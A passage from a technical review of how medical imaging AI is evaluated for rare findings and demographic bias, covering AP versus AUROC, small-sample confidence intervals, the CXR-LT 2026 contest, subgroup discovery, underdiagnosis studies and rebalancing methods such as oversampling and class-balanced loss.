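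AP can also favour groups in which the disease is common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever correction to the ranking raised the overall score most. Selecting by AUPRC, which AP estimates, mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both about equally. On four real datasets, none of which contained images, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, and the bias grew as the difference in prevalence increased. Their theorem on this bias assumes perfectly calibrated scores in the group with lower prevalence, which few imaging models have.

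McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that recommended AUPRC for uneven classes. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The case for AUROC is stronger when comparing findings or patient groups that differ in prevalence, because differences in AP reflect both the model's skill and the number of cases. Precision matters for deciding whether to use a tool in a particular clinic. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a contest on spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, points out that neither AUROC nor AP gives the number of false alarms staff would have to check. To estimate that number, a hospital needs to apply the sensitivity and false positive rate at the chosen threshold to its own prevalence, as in the table above.

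### How many positive cases are enough?

Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases, so adding healthy scans doesn't make the estimate more precise. If a model flags 8 of 10 cases, the simplest 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p as the observed sensitivity, n as the number of positives and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

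The table applies it to an observed sensitivity of 80% and shows how many unselected scans would, on average, yield that many positives for a finding present in 0.1% of scans.

| Positive cases | Cases flagged | 95% interval | Scans needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 100,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 400,000 |

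In a test with 10 positive cases, a model that misses half of all patients with the finding could get the same result as one that misses 6%. If 1 in 1,000 scans shows the finding, 100,000 scans will contain 100 positive cases on average but could contain fewer, so a team that wants a 95% chance of at least 100 needs about 117,000 scans.

Comparing two patient groups takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one group and 70% in another, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 290 positive cases in each group. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each group needs about 290,000 scans.

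Teams can reduce the number of scans by searching reports for the finding and adding only those cases. The finding is then more common in the test set than in practice, so teams must recalculate precision for real use. The search also favours cases that a radiologist noticed and named, which are probably easier than average. Dong and colleagues give this as one possible reason why every team in the second task scored a higher mAP on the 79 images from the outside hospital than on the 305 from PadChest. A search can still find too few cases. The outside set had three images of infarction (dead lung tissue) and one of osteopenia (low bone density), and the PadChest set had no infarctions.

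### The very rare findings in CXR-LT 2026

Hydropneumothorax, in which air and fluid collect together around the lung, shows how very few positive images can affect AP. The six ranked entries scored from nearly zero to perfect on this finding. Dong and colleagues do not list the number of positive images for each finding, but all six scores are consistent with exactly one in the test set. If so, AP is 1 divided by that image's position in the model's ranking. The last two columns are calculated from this assumption and the 1,400 test images.

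| Entry | AP for hydropneumothorax | Implied position of the one positive | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000 | 1st | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.013 | about 77th | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.003 | between 286th and 400th | 0.71–0.80 |
| Fourth | 0.167 | 6th | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 0.009 | about 111th | 0.92 |
| Sixth | 0.008 | about 125th | 0.91 |

If one other X-ray had scored higher than this one, the winner's AP would have been 0.5, and its mAP over all 30 findings would have fallen by 0.017.

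Similar effects largely explain the size of the winner's lead. The winner beat the runner-up by 0.103 in mAP, and five findings account for 0.100 of that: hydropneumothorax, emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), pneumothorax, free air in the abdomen and air under the skin. On the other 25 findings, the two entries differ by an average of 0.003. The winner may really be better at these five findings, but the test set can't establish that.

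The contest's "very rare" band appears to consist of these five and the azygos lobe, a harmless variant of the lung's shape, because averaging the six scores reproduces the band's score for every team. Pneumothorax appears in 0.4% of PadChest examinations, well above the 0.1% cut-off. The organisers therefore seem to have counted how often each finding appears in the small radiologist-checked sets, not in the training data. If so, the findings in this band have the least reliable scores, but not necessarily the fewest training examples.

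Only four of the six teams did worse at every step from common to very rare findings, and the step from rare to very rare depends on a handful of images. The winner did far better on very rare findings than on rare ones. Dong and colleagues nevertheless say that performance "consistently decreases" as findings become rarer.

The published confidence intervals don't solve this problem. The organisers drew 1,000 random samples from the test images, with replacement, and recalculated the scores each time, leaving out any finding with no positive image in that sample. If a finding has only one positive image, about 37% of the samples will miss it. In the rest, the winning model still ranks that image first, so its AP stays at or near 1.000. Resampling therefore can't show how the model would do on a second patient with the finding. It can also shift the whole interval. The runner-up's mAP of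 0.483 lies near the bottom of its interval of 0.473 to 0.543, probably because many samples leave out findings on which it did badly.

### Equal groups still show a gap

Researchers often summarise fairness as the gap between a model's best and worst patient group. Chance alone makes that gap larger than zero, because some groups happen to include easier cases than others. If a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 50 positive cases, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about 17 points on average. The expected gap falls to about 12 points with 100 positive cases per group and about 4 with 1,000. Adding groups widens the gap, since there are more chances for an extreme result.

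One useful check compares the observed gap with the gap between random groups of the same size. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) did this in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* for models that detect three common findings. They grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse shapes and fine detail, which depends partly on the machine and its processing. They also made random groups with the same sizes and mix of positives and negatives.

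AUROC varied more between the image-based groups than between the random ones for every number of groups from two to ten, and at most nearly twice as much. The image properties therefore seem to affect accuracy, but a reader who saw only the image-based groups would mistake much of the chance variation for a weakness of the model. Halimi and colleagues work for the company AZmed.

Statistical tests also need to allow for the number of groups. If a team compares each of 20 groups with the rest of the patients at the 5% level, it should expect about one false discovery even if the AI is equally accurate for all of them.

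### Searching for weak subsets nobody has labelled

The most direct way to find a weak subset is to label more attributes, as Oakden-Rayner did with the locations of hip fractures. This gives a clear answer, but only for attributes that someone thought to label. If 1% of positive cases have an attribute, a radiologist has to review about 10,000 positives to find 100 examples.

Reviewing a model's errors can reveal unexpected problems, such as missed pneumothoraces in patients without chest drains, but it works less well for small subsets. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positive cases, 10 of them from a rare subset, and the model misses half of those 10 and 10% of the rest. Only 5 of the 104 misses come from the rare subset, so a reviewer would probably not see a pattern.

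Slice discovery automates the search by clustering images, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with X-rays. Newer methods typically group images that have similar features in a separate, pretrained network and similar scores from the classifier. Researchers then measure accuracy in each group and look for what its images have in common.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to chest X-rays and skin images. In the skin collection, they found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the classifier labelled correctly only 5% of the time. That is about 37 of 738 lesions, so the classifier must have raised false alarms on at least 684 of the benign ones. Grouping by recorded patient and lesion characteristics had not revealed this problem.

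In their larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for enlarged hearts on 22,281 X-rays from CheXpert. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 discovered groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded characteristics such as age, sex and X-ray view.

Part of that wider range comes from the clustering method. Because it uses the classifier's score, it tends to put flagged images in some groups and unflagged ones in others, which pushes their sensitivities apart. In the group with an accuracy of 0.61, the classifier flagged almost every image as positive, and about 61% of those calls were right. Sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity (the share of negatives correctly left unflagged) was 0.02. Only this group differed significantly from the rest in AUROC.

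Another group was more informative because many of its X-rays showed a pacemaker, which suggests that the classifier treated the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. However, Bissoto and colleagues could not explain several groups from the recorded characteristics. Two groups with similar profiles had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15, but the first figure has an interval of about 0.21 to 0.57, so the real difference may be much smaller. The results also depended on the pretrained network. Four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease with a network trained on biomedical images, and none were with a network trained on general images.

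Nobody knows the true weak subsets in real data, so some researchers plant them. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR images with three deliberate flaws. In one, side views made up only 2% of the positive training images for enlarged hearts. They then counted how many of the ten images that best fitted a discovered group came from the planted subset.

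With images alone, the share was 62% for the rare side views, compared with 30% among all of the classifier's errors. For a misleading link with medical devices, it was 57%, compared with 47% among all errors. For wrong labels, it was 67%, no higher than among all errors. Adding the scan's recorded details raised the share for side views to 76%, which is unsurprising because those details include the view.

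These conditions were favorable because the planted subset made up 20% of each 300-image test set, or 60 images. With wrong labels, a version that used only the recorded details failed to produce a valid group in more than half of the runs.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, instead trained models to predict missing attributes, such as image quality or the patient's age band, using a small labelled set. They compared the resulting groups with the attribute on which the classifier was known to fail. The groups matched it in 83% of cases for eye images and 82% for skin images, compared with 38% and 29% for clusters based on images alone. For chest X-rays, the method did no better than the clusters (71% and 72%). The method can only check attributes that appear in the labelled set, so it is unlikely to find an unfamiliar kind of failure.

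None of these tests shows that automated methods can find subsets as rare as those in the contest. The smallest group in the 2026 CheXpert study had 223 images. An attribute present in 0.1% of that test set would appear in about 22 images, which the clustering would probably spread across larger groups.

### Tests designed for rare cases

In *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose building test sets around rare events and subtle early disease, so that common conditions don't dominate. They also want minimum performance standards for dangerous conditions, separate results for patient subgroups, and scores that penalise a missed emergency more than a wrongly labelled benign finding. All four authors also worked on CXR-LT 2026, whose results illustrate the need for these changes. They do not say how many cases such a test should include.

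A minimum standard for sensitivity is meaningful only if the test set has enough positive cases. Suppose a regulator requires the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 80%. With 100 positive cases, a model would have to find 88 of them. With 30, it would have to find 29. With 10, no model could pass, because even finding all 10 gives a lower limit of 72%.

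## Which patients bear the missed findings and the false alarms?

Missed findings affect patients who have the disease, and false alarms affect those who do not. When a finding is rare among the patients scanned, the second group is much larger.

### Patients with rare, early or unusually placed disease

The best-documented misses affect patients whose disease is subtle or still untreated. The Australian hip fracture network missed subtle fractures more often, and the NIH pneumothorax model did worse on patients without a chest drain. These patients may not share a sex, age or race, so an audit that compares only demographic groups can overlook them.

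Early skin cancers pose the same problem. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on dermoscopy, in which doctors examine skin through a lit magnifier. In one series of melanomas that doctors found by monitoring moles over time, 59% had none of the usual signs. The doctors recognised these only by comparing the new image with an older one, which a model that scores a single image can't do.

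Algorithms are also weak on diagnoses missing from their training data. In a 2019 skin image contest, the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set closer to clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult, although image artefacts also affected the results.

The signs of disease vary across the body. On the palms and soles, doctors judge pigment by where it lies relative to the skin ridges, and on the face by how it surrounds the hair follicles. Pham and colleagues list the limited data on uncommon cancers and on sites like these among the field's main gaps.

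### Are the scarce attributes more common in some groups?

A program can be equally accurate for men and women on every type of nodule and still miss more cancers in women, if women more often have the type it misses.

*Lung Nodule Consistency and Relative Risk of Future Lung Cancer Diagnosis* covers 26,455 people who had CT scans in the American National Lung Screening Trial. Among participants diagnosed with lung cancer, 26.7% of women and 12.6% of men had a ground-glass nodule, while the shares with a solid nodule were nearly equal (69.6% and 68.5%). Having a ground-glass nodule multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 2.68 in women and 1.68 in men. Women were 50% more likely than men to have such a nodule, according to Imaging Technology News (2015).

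Suppose a program finds 90% of solid cancers and 65% of ground-glass ones, in both sexes. If 26.7% of women's cancers and 12.6% of men's are ground-glass, it would find 83% of the women's cancers and 87% of the men's. The illustration is rough because some participants had more than one type of nodule.

The difference may be larger between populations. *Gender Disparities and Lung Cancer Screening Outcomes* studied people in East Asia who had never smoked and chose to have a screening CT. Of the cancers found in men, 83.8% appeared as subsolid nodules (ground-glass or part-solid), and the share in women was similar. In the American trial, whose participants had smoked heavily, at most 23% of the men with lung cancer had a nodule of either type. A program that finds 65% of subsolid cancers and 90% of solid ones would find only about 69% of the cancers in the East Asian men. Because these men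 were East Asian and had also never smoked, the comparison can't separate the effects of ancestry and smoking.

The share of women with dense breasts also varies by group, most clearly by age. According to *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care*, 40–50% of women aged 40–44 have them, compared with 20–30% of those aged 70–74. *Mammographic density and ageing*, which pooled data on 11,423 women from 22 countries, found that density falls with age in most population groups.

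Breast density also varies with ancestry. *Factors Associated with Longitudinal Changes in Mammographic Density* reports dense breasts in 61.6% of Asian, 49.4% of White and 36.7% of Hispanic women among 3,392 postmenopausal women. *Distribution of dense breasts using screening mammography in Korean women* (Bae, Shin and colleagues, 2014) reports them in 78% of 231,058 women screened in South Korea, and in 95% of the youngest age group. The Korean figure is probably higher partly because screening there started at age 30.

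The evidence on breast density in Black women is mixed. *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care* reports higher density after adjustment for age and body weight. *Determinants of Mammographic Breast Density by Race Among a Large Screening Population* found that African American women were more likely than White women to have extremely dense breasts but less likely to be in the next-densest category. The direction of the difference also depended on body mass index.

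In the Emory data, women with dense breasts had about 1.9 to 2.5 times the risk of a false alarm. If density doubled the risk everywhere and nothing else differed, the Asian women in the postmenopausal group would get about 18% more false alarms than the Hispanic women. *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care* reports that minority women with dense breasts are less likely to be sent for extra imaging, so a missed cancer may also be harder to catch later.

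None of these studies of nodules and breast density ran an AI system. The unequal burden is therefore an inference from results on how common an attribute is in each group and separate results on how well AI handles it.

### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

Most research on who bears the errors compares demographic groups directly. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) opened the debate with *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a standard network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a combination of all three, with 707,626 images in total.

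The network predicted each disease label and a "no finding" label, which means the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a finding whom the model labels "no finding". They compared this rate across groups, using one threshold for everyone, chosen to maximise the F1 score.

In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection in the study with data on race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. But the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates.

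Women also had the higher rate in CheXpert and in the combined collection, but in the NIH collection the highest rates were in men and patients over 80. The researchers point to the small number of patients over 80 and to the NIH hospital's practice of admitting only patients whose illness it is studying.

Patients whom the model wrongly classified as healthy were also more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. A lung lesion may be cancer, so these misses could be serious.

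Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. They argued that random errors would raise both, so the model must be selectively calling these groups healthy. But this pattern also appears when a group's scores are shifted in one direction and everyone has the same threshold, so it shows the direction of the errors but not their cause.

Their confidence intervals come from training the network five times and testing it on the same patients each time, so they leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients in each group.

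The pattern was different for another measure in the study, the share of patients called healthy by the model who were actually sick. This share tended to be lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones. The table shows how this can happen, using CheXpert's shares of healthy patients among Black women under 40 and White women over 40, with invented error rates.

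| Per 1,000 patients | Black women under 40 | White women over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy | 210 | 70 |
| Sick | 790 | 930 |
| Sick and called healthy | 158 (20% of the sick) | 112 (12% of the sick) |
| Healthy and called healthy | 168 (80% of the healthy) | 49 (70% of the healthy) |
| Share of "healthy" calls that are wrong | 48% | 70% |

Sick women in the younger group are more likely to be missed, but a "healthy" result is more likely to be correct in that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider the miss rate more important because a patient who is wrongly sent home gets no treatment.

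### The objection about prevalence and labels

The table's two shares of healthy patients come from a reply to the study. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue that the study's design can't show whether the models are biased. They first argue that groups with different disease prevalence will have different error rates at a shared threshold. In CheXpert, 7–9% of X-rays from women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 14–21% for women under 40, depending on race.

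A model that can recognise a patient's group from the image will therefore tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores, just as prevalence can shift the scores for portable and fixed X-ray machines. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models for chest X-rays, skin images and eye images all encode information about age, race and sex, which suggests that models can recognise such groups.

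Their second point is that if doctors overlook disease more often in one group, some of that group's sick patients carry a "no finding" label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so the test labels have the same kinds of errors as the training labels. A model would then score better by repeating the doctors' mistakes than by detecting the disease they missed. The labels are also noisy in general. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists in which the F1 score for CheXpert's "no finding" label was only 0.76.

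These objections do not show that the models are fair, and Bernhardt and colleagues say they are not claiming that. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that a group whose members are more often wrongly cleared is at a disadvantage even if lower prevalence is the reason. The remedy still depends on the cause, because adjusting a threshold can correct for prevalence, but correcting biased labels requires labelling the images again. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also criticised Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues for attributing differences to a group without ruling out other explanations.

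Glocker, Jones and colleagues tested the first objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained similar networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

| Error | Collection | White, original test set | Black, original test set | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
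|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick but called "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick but called "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion missed | CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Pleural effusion missed | MIMIC-CXR | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Resampling removed most or all of the gap for "no finding" but left the gap for effusion almost unchanged. Black patients also had fewer false alarms for effusion than White patients, so their effusion scores were probably lower overall. In both collections, effusion is less common in Black patients (33% vs. 41% in CheXpert and 16% vs. 27% in MIMIC-CXR). A model trained on either collection could therefore learn to give Black patients lower scores, and rebalancing the test images would not undo that.

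Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other collection and found similar gaps. They take this as a sign that the gaps come from the mix of test patients rather than the model. But both collections have the same racial difference in effusion, so the swap does not rule out a learned bias.

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, argue that label noise is probably not a major cause of these gaps. Eight radiologists disagreed with the majority on 9.6% of readings for White patients and 8.7% for Asian patients. However, the comparison by race includes no Black patients. It also measures how often radiologists disagree about the same X-ray, which is weak evidence of whether the original reports missed disease.

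In the same study, the area under the precision-recall curve differed by up to 8.7 points between racial groups, compared with 4.1 between age groups and 1.6 between the sexes. Some of the racial gap comes from differences in how common each finding is, which affect this score. For example, 18.3% of Black patients had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of White patients.

### Similar ranking, different errors at one threshold

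Lotfinia and colleagues tested 133 models, while earlier work had usually tested one or two. They built the models by training simple classifiers on top of 13 publicly available image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Of the 133 models, 117 detect one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, 8 detect skin cancer and 8 detect glaucoma, an eye disease. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of true cases in a validation set.

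In the two hospital datasets that record race, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, racial groups differed significantly in false positive rate but not in AUROC. The difference in false positive rate was significant in 107 of the 117 chest X-ray models for MIMIC-CXR and 54 for CheXpert. In the median model, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 unaffected X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, and 6 more in CheXpert, than the group with the fewest.

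Fewer false alarms often came with more missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. White patients had the highest false positive rate in 75. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69.

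The pattern was strong among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40. The median model raised false alarms on 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28 of every 100 from White patients. The models caught 50% of true cases among Hispanic patients and 70% among White patients. But when the researchers included all ages, racial differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant in any model at either hospital. Sensitivity estimates are less precise than estimates of false-alarm rates because far fewer X-rays have a given finding than lack it.

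Pooling data from different hospitals can create misleading racial differences. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the chest X-rays, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

These results suggest that the models often give one group higher scores than another while ranking patients about equally well within each group. The choice of encoder doesn't seem to be the cause, because the difference in false alarms also appeared with a network with random weights and no pretraining. Pretraining on equal numbers of patients from each racial group did not remove the difference. The median difference was 9.6 false alarms per 100 X-rays with balanced pretraining and 8.9 without.

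The shift could come from prevalence, labels, the type of X-ray machine or something else. The researchers balanced only the encoders' pretraining data. They did not test balancing the final classifier's data or using separate thresholds for each group.

The study also does not show that the models rank all groups equally well. To check how well their test could detect a real difference, Lotfinia and colleagues assigned race to patients at random, then added noise to the scores of the smallest group. The test detected the resulting AUROC gap only 25% of the time when the median gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. This check used patients from both hospitals, so the test would probably miss more real differences within a single hospital. All 13 findings were also broad categories such as fracture and lung lesion, so the results provide little evidence about a rare finding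 in a small racial group.

Age, by contrast, affected how well the models ranked patients as well as their error rates. Within hospitals, the AUROC differed significantly between age bands in 64 of the 117 models, and the false positive rate did in 116. Age also explained most of the differences by insurance. Within hospitals, the false positive rate differed by insurance in 116 models, but in only 18 when the researchers compared patients of similar ages. This suggests that the higher underdiagnosis rate for Medicaid patients in the 2021 study may partly reflect their age.

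### Models that combine images and text

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested whether the same problem affects CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. It answers questions such as whether a patient has a pleural effusion. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of three radiologists, but its miss rates differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly labelled women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than other patients.

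The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it looks. If the 666 images had the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 would come from Black patients, and fewer would show any particular finding. The researchers averaged the three radiologists' results, which reduces chance variation, but had only one set of results from CheXzero. They also used one threshold for all patients, so the gaps may come partly from shifted scores, as in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues.

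Yang and colleagues then looked at 48 findings in PadChest. For 31 of them, the miss rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. This interval is implausibly narrow for a finding with only 102 images. With about 51 images per sex, chance alone would give an interval of roughly 15 to 20 points on either side. For a tracheostomy tube, a breathing tube in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, but the 163 images probably included only about 14 from the younger group. The large number of age gaps is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

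A general-purpose language model's accuracy can also vary with a patient's stated race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Of the 10 instances in which accuracy was significantly lower for a racial group, 4 involved Black patients. If the instances were spread at random across the four racial groups, Black patients would account for 2.5 on average and for 4 or more about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models do worst for Black patients. There were no significant differences when the models were prompted to reason step by step.

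### Darker skin

In a widely cited study described by Pham and colleagues, Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology AI on a varied set of images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The systems were less accurate on darker skin and uncommon diseases, and further training on suitable images narrowed the gap.

Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the same image set with two larger ones and found no significant difference by skin type in AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate for any of their eight skin models. This does not contradict the earlier result. The test set had only 689 images of the two darkest skin types, compared with 2,394 of the two lightest, and an AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.07 in a typical model to count as significant. They also trained their models partly on images from the same sets, which could have reduced the gap.

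Studies in clinics have not resolved the question. PROVE-AI tested a melanoma algorithm on 435 patients, 96% of whom were White.

### Children

Chest X-ray collections include few children. Yang and colleagues list no patients under 18 in MIMIC-CXR and only 103 images of them among CheXpert's 223,458. The NIH collection has 5,402 such images and PadChest has 5,529.

In the 2021 study, patients aged 0 to 20 had the highest underdiagnosis rate of any age group in MIMIC-CXR. If that collection has no patients under 18, the result applies only to young adults. The NIH collection provides better evidence about children, because they account for about four-fifths of its images from patients aged 0 to 20. In that collection, girls and young women had the highest underdiagnosis rate of any female age group. But the diseases and patients at this research hospital are unusual, so the result may not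 apply to children elsewhere.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Lotfinia and colleagues reported separate results for children. Yang and colleagues compared patients aged 18 to 40 with those over 80, and Lotfinia and colleagues put everyone under 40 into one group. Lotfinia and colleagues did use a Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays, but they did not compare groups within it.

### What a miss costs

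The harm from a missed finding depends on the disease and on how soon the patient is scanned again. If a program mistakes a solid 10 mm nodule for a ground-glass one, the next scan under the American lung-screening rules comes nine months late. In those nine months, a cancer that doubles in volume every 100 days would grow from 10 mm to about 19 mm, while one that doubles every 400 days would reach about 12 mm. These growth calculations do not estimate how many more patients would die.

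Missing a ground-glass nodule usually matters less. *Clinical outcomes of ground glass nodules* (Hammer, 2026) cites estimates that about a quarter of them are temporary inflammation and disappear. Most of the rest are cancers or early forms of cancer, but cancers in subsolid nodules grow more slowly and are less likely to return than those in solid nodules.

Finding more of these nodules can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In the East Asian study of people who had never smoked, surgeons removed 97.3% of the cancers that screening found in men, and none of the men died of lung cancer within five years. Early surgery may have saved some of them, but others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. The survival figure alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

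### What a false alarm costs

False alarms lead to extra scans, biopsies, expense and worry. In PROVE-AI, the algorithm flagged 92 of 95 melanomas and about 318 of the 508 other lesions. If doctors biopsied every flagged lesion, they would remove about 3.5 harmless or less dangerous lesions for each melanoma. Doctors can overrule the algorithm, so the actual number depends on how they use it.

A randomised trial of 315 people at high risk of melanoma measured the effects of closer monitoring, although it did not test an AI system. One group had whole-body photography, repeated dermoscopy and remote specialist review every six months in addition to their usual care. Pham and colleagues report that this group had more biopsies or removals and higher costs, while doctors found a similar number of cancers in both groups over two years. An AI tool that flags more lesions could have the same effect,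 but the trial tested several measures at once, so it can't show which one caused the extra procedures.

### Harm to patients is mostly inferred

The studies of chest X-ray models by race, sex and age all used archived images. No doctor acted on the models' results, so the studies have no data on delayed treatments, unnecessary biopsies or deaths that the models caused. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues inferred harm from the models' error rates. Their reasoning is sound for a tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first, but a radiologist who reads every X-ray may catch some of the findings a model misses.

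Research on bias also concentrates on data. The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* found that 38% of the sources of bias that studies reported concerned who is represented in the data, while 12% concerned effects after deployment. Pham and colleagues conclude that randomised studies are still needed to measure how dermatology AI affects patients' treatment and safety.

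Error rates can rise in real use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public health settings in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity fell as low as 14%, partly because the cameras there took poorer images. At that specificity, the algorithm flags 86 of every 100 people without the disease. These figures do not show how many people lost their sight or made an unnecessary trip to a specialist.

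## Can different training or different thresholds recover the missed cases?

A developer whose model misses too many rare cases can train it differently, which may improve how it ranks the scans, or lower its alert threshold. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. In the larger of their two collections, changes in training made almost no difference. Lower thresholds recovered some of the missed cases but tripled the number of alerts.

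Most of the training methods come from research on everyday photographs. To see what each one does, suppose a collection has 20,000 solid nodules and 20 pure ground-glass ones, and a model has to tell them apart.

### Showing the rare cases more often

Oversampling repeats rare images during training. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe the usual versions with one formula. If class j has n_j images, the chance that the next training image comes from that class is

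p_j = n_j^q / (sum of n_i^q over all classes)

With q = 1, every image is equally likely to be drawn, and ground-glass nodules make up 0.1% of the images drawn. With q = 0, every class is equally likely to be drawn, and ground-glass nodules make up 50%. With q = 1/2, they make up about 3%.

At q = 0, with 20,020 draws per pass, each ground-glass image appears about 500 times per pass and each solid one about once every two passes. A large network can easily memorise 20 images repeated that often. At q = 1/2, each ground-glass image appears about 31 times per pass.

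Oversampling is harder with chest X-rays because one image can show several findings. Repeating an X-ray to add examples of free abdominal air also repeats any pleural effusion it shows. The winning team in the 2026 CXR-LT contest repeated each image according to its rarest finding (*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification*, 2026). The factor was √(T/f), up to a cap, where f is the share of images with that finding and T is a cut-off. If T were 1%, an image whose rarest finding is present in 0.01% of images would appear ten times as often, if the cap allowed it.

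### Making rare cases count for more

A developer can multiply each image's loss by a weight instead of repeating images. The simplest weight is one divided by the number of images in the class, which makes a ground-glass nodule count 1,000 times as much as a solid one.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that such weights overcorrect, because the 20,000th solid nodule probably looks much like earlier ones. They treat a class as N distinct examples. If the first n − 1 images cover E_(n−1) of these, the next image repeats something already covered with probability E_(n−1)/N. On average, the number covered is therefore

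E_n = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E_(n−1)

With β = 1 − 1/N, this gives E_n = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), which Cui and colleagues call the effective number of samples. Each class gets a weight proportional to 1/E_n.

| β | Effective number for 20 images | Effective number for 20,000 images | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.9999 | 20.0 | 8,647 | 433 |
| Approaching 1 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

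At β = 0.999, a ground-glass nodule therefore counts about 50 times as much as a solid one. Nobody knows the true N for each class, so Cui and colleagues use one β for the whole dataset and tune it. Researchers' weighting methods vary widely. The contest winners set β to 0.9999 and then used an exponent to make the weights less extreme. *Med-AR* (2026), a chest X-ray model, uses a different formula, which weights positives only 2.7 times as much as negatives for a finding present in 0.1% of images.

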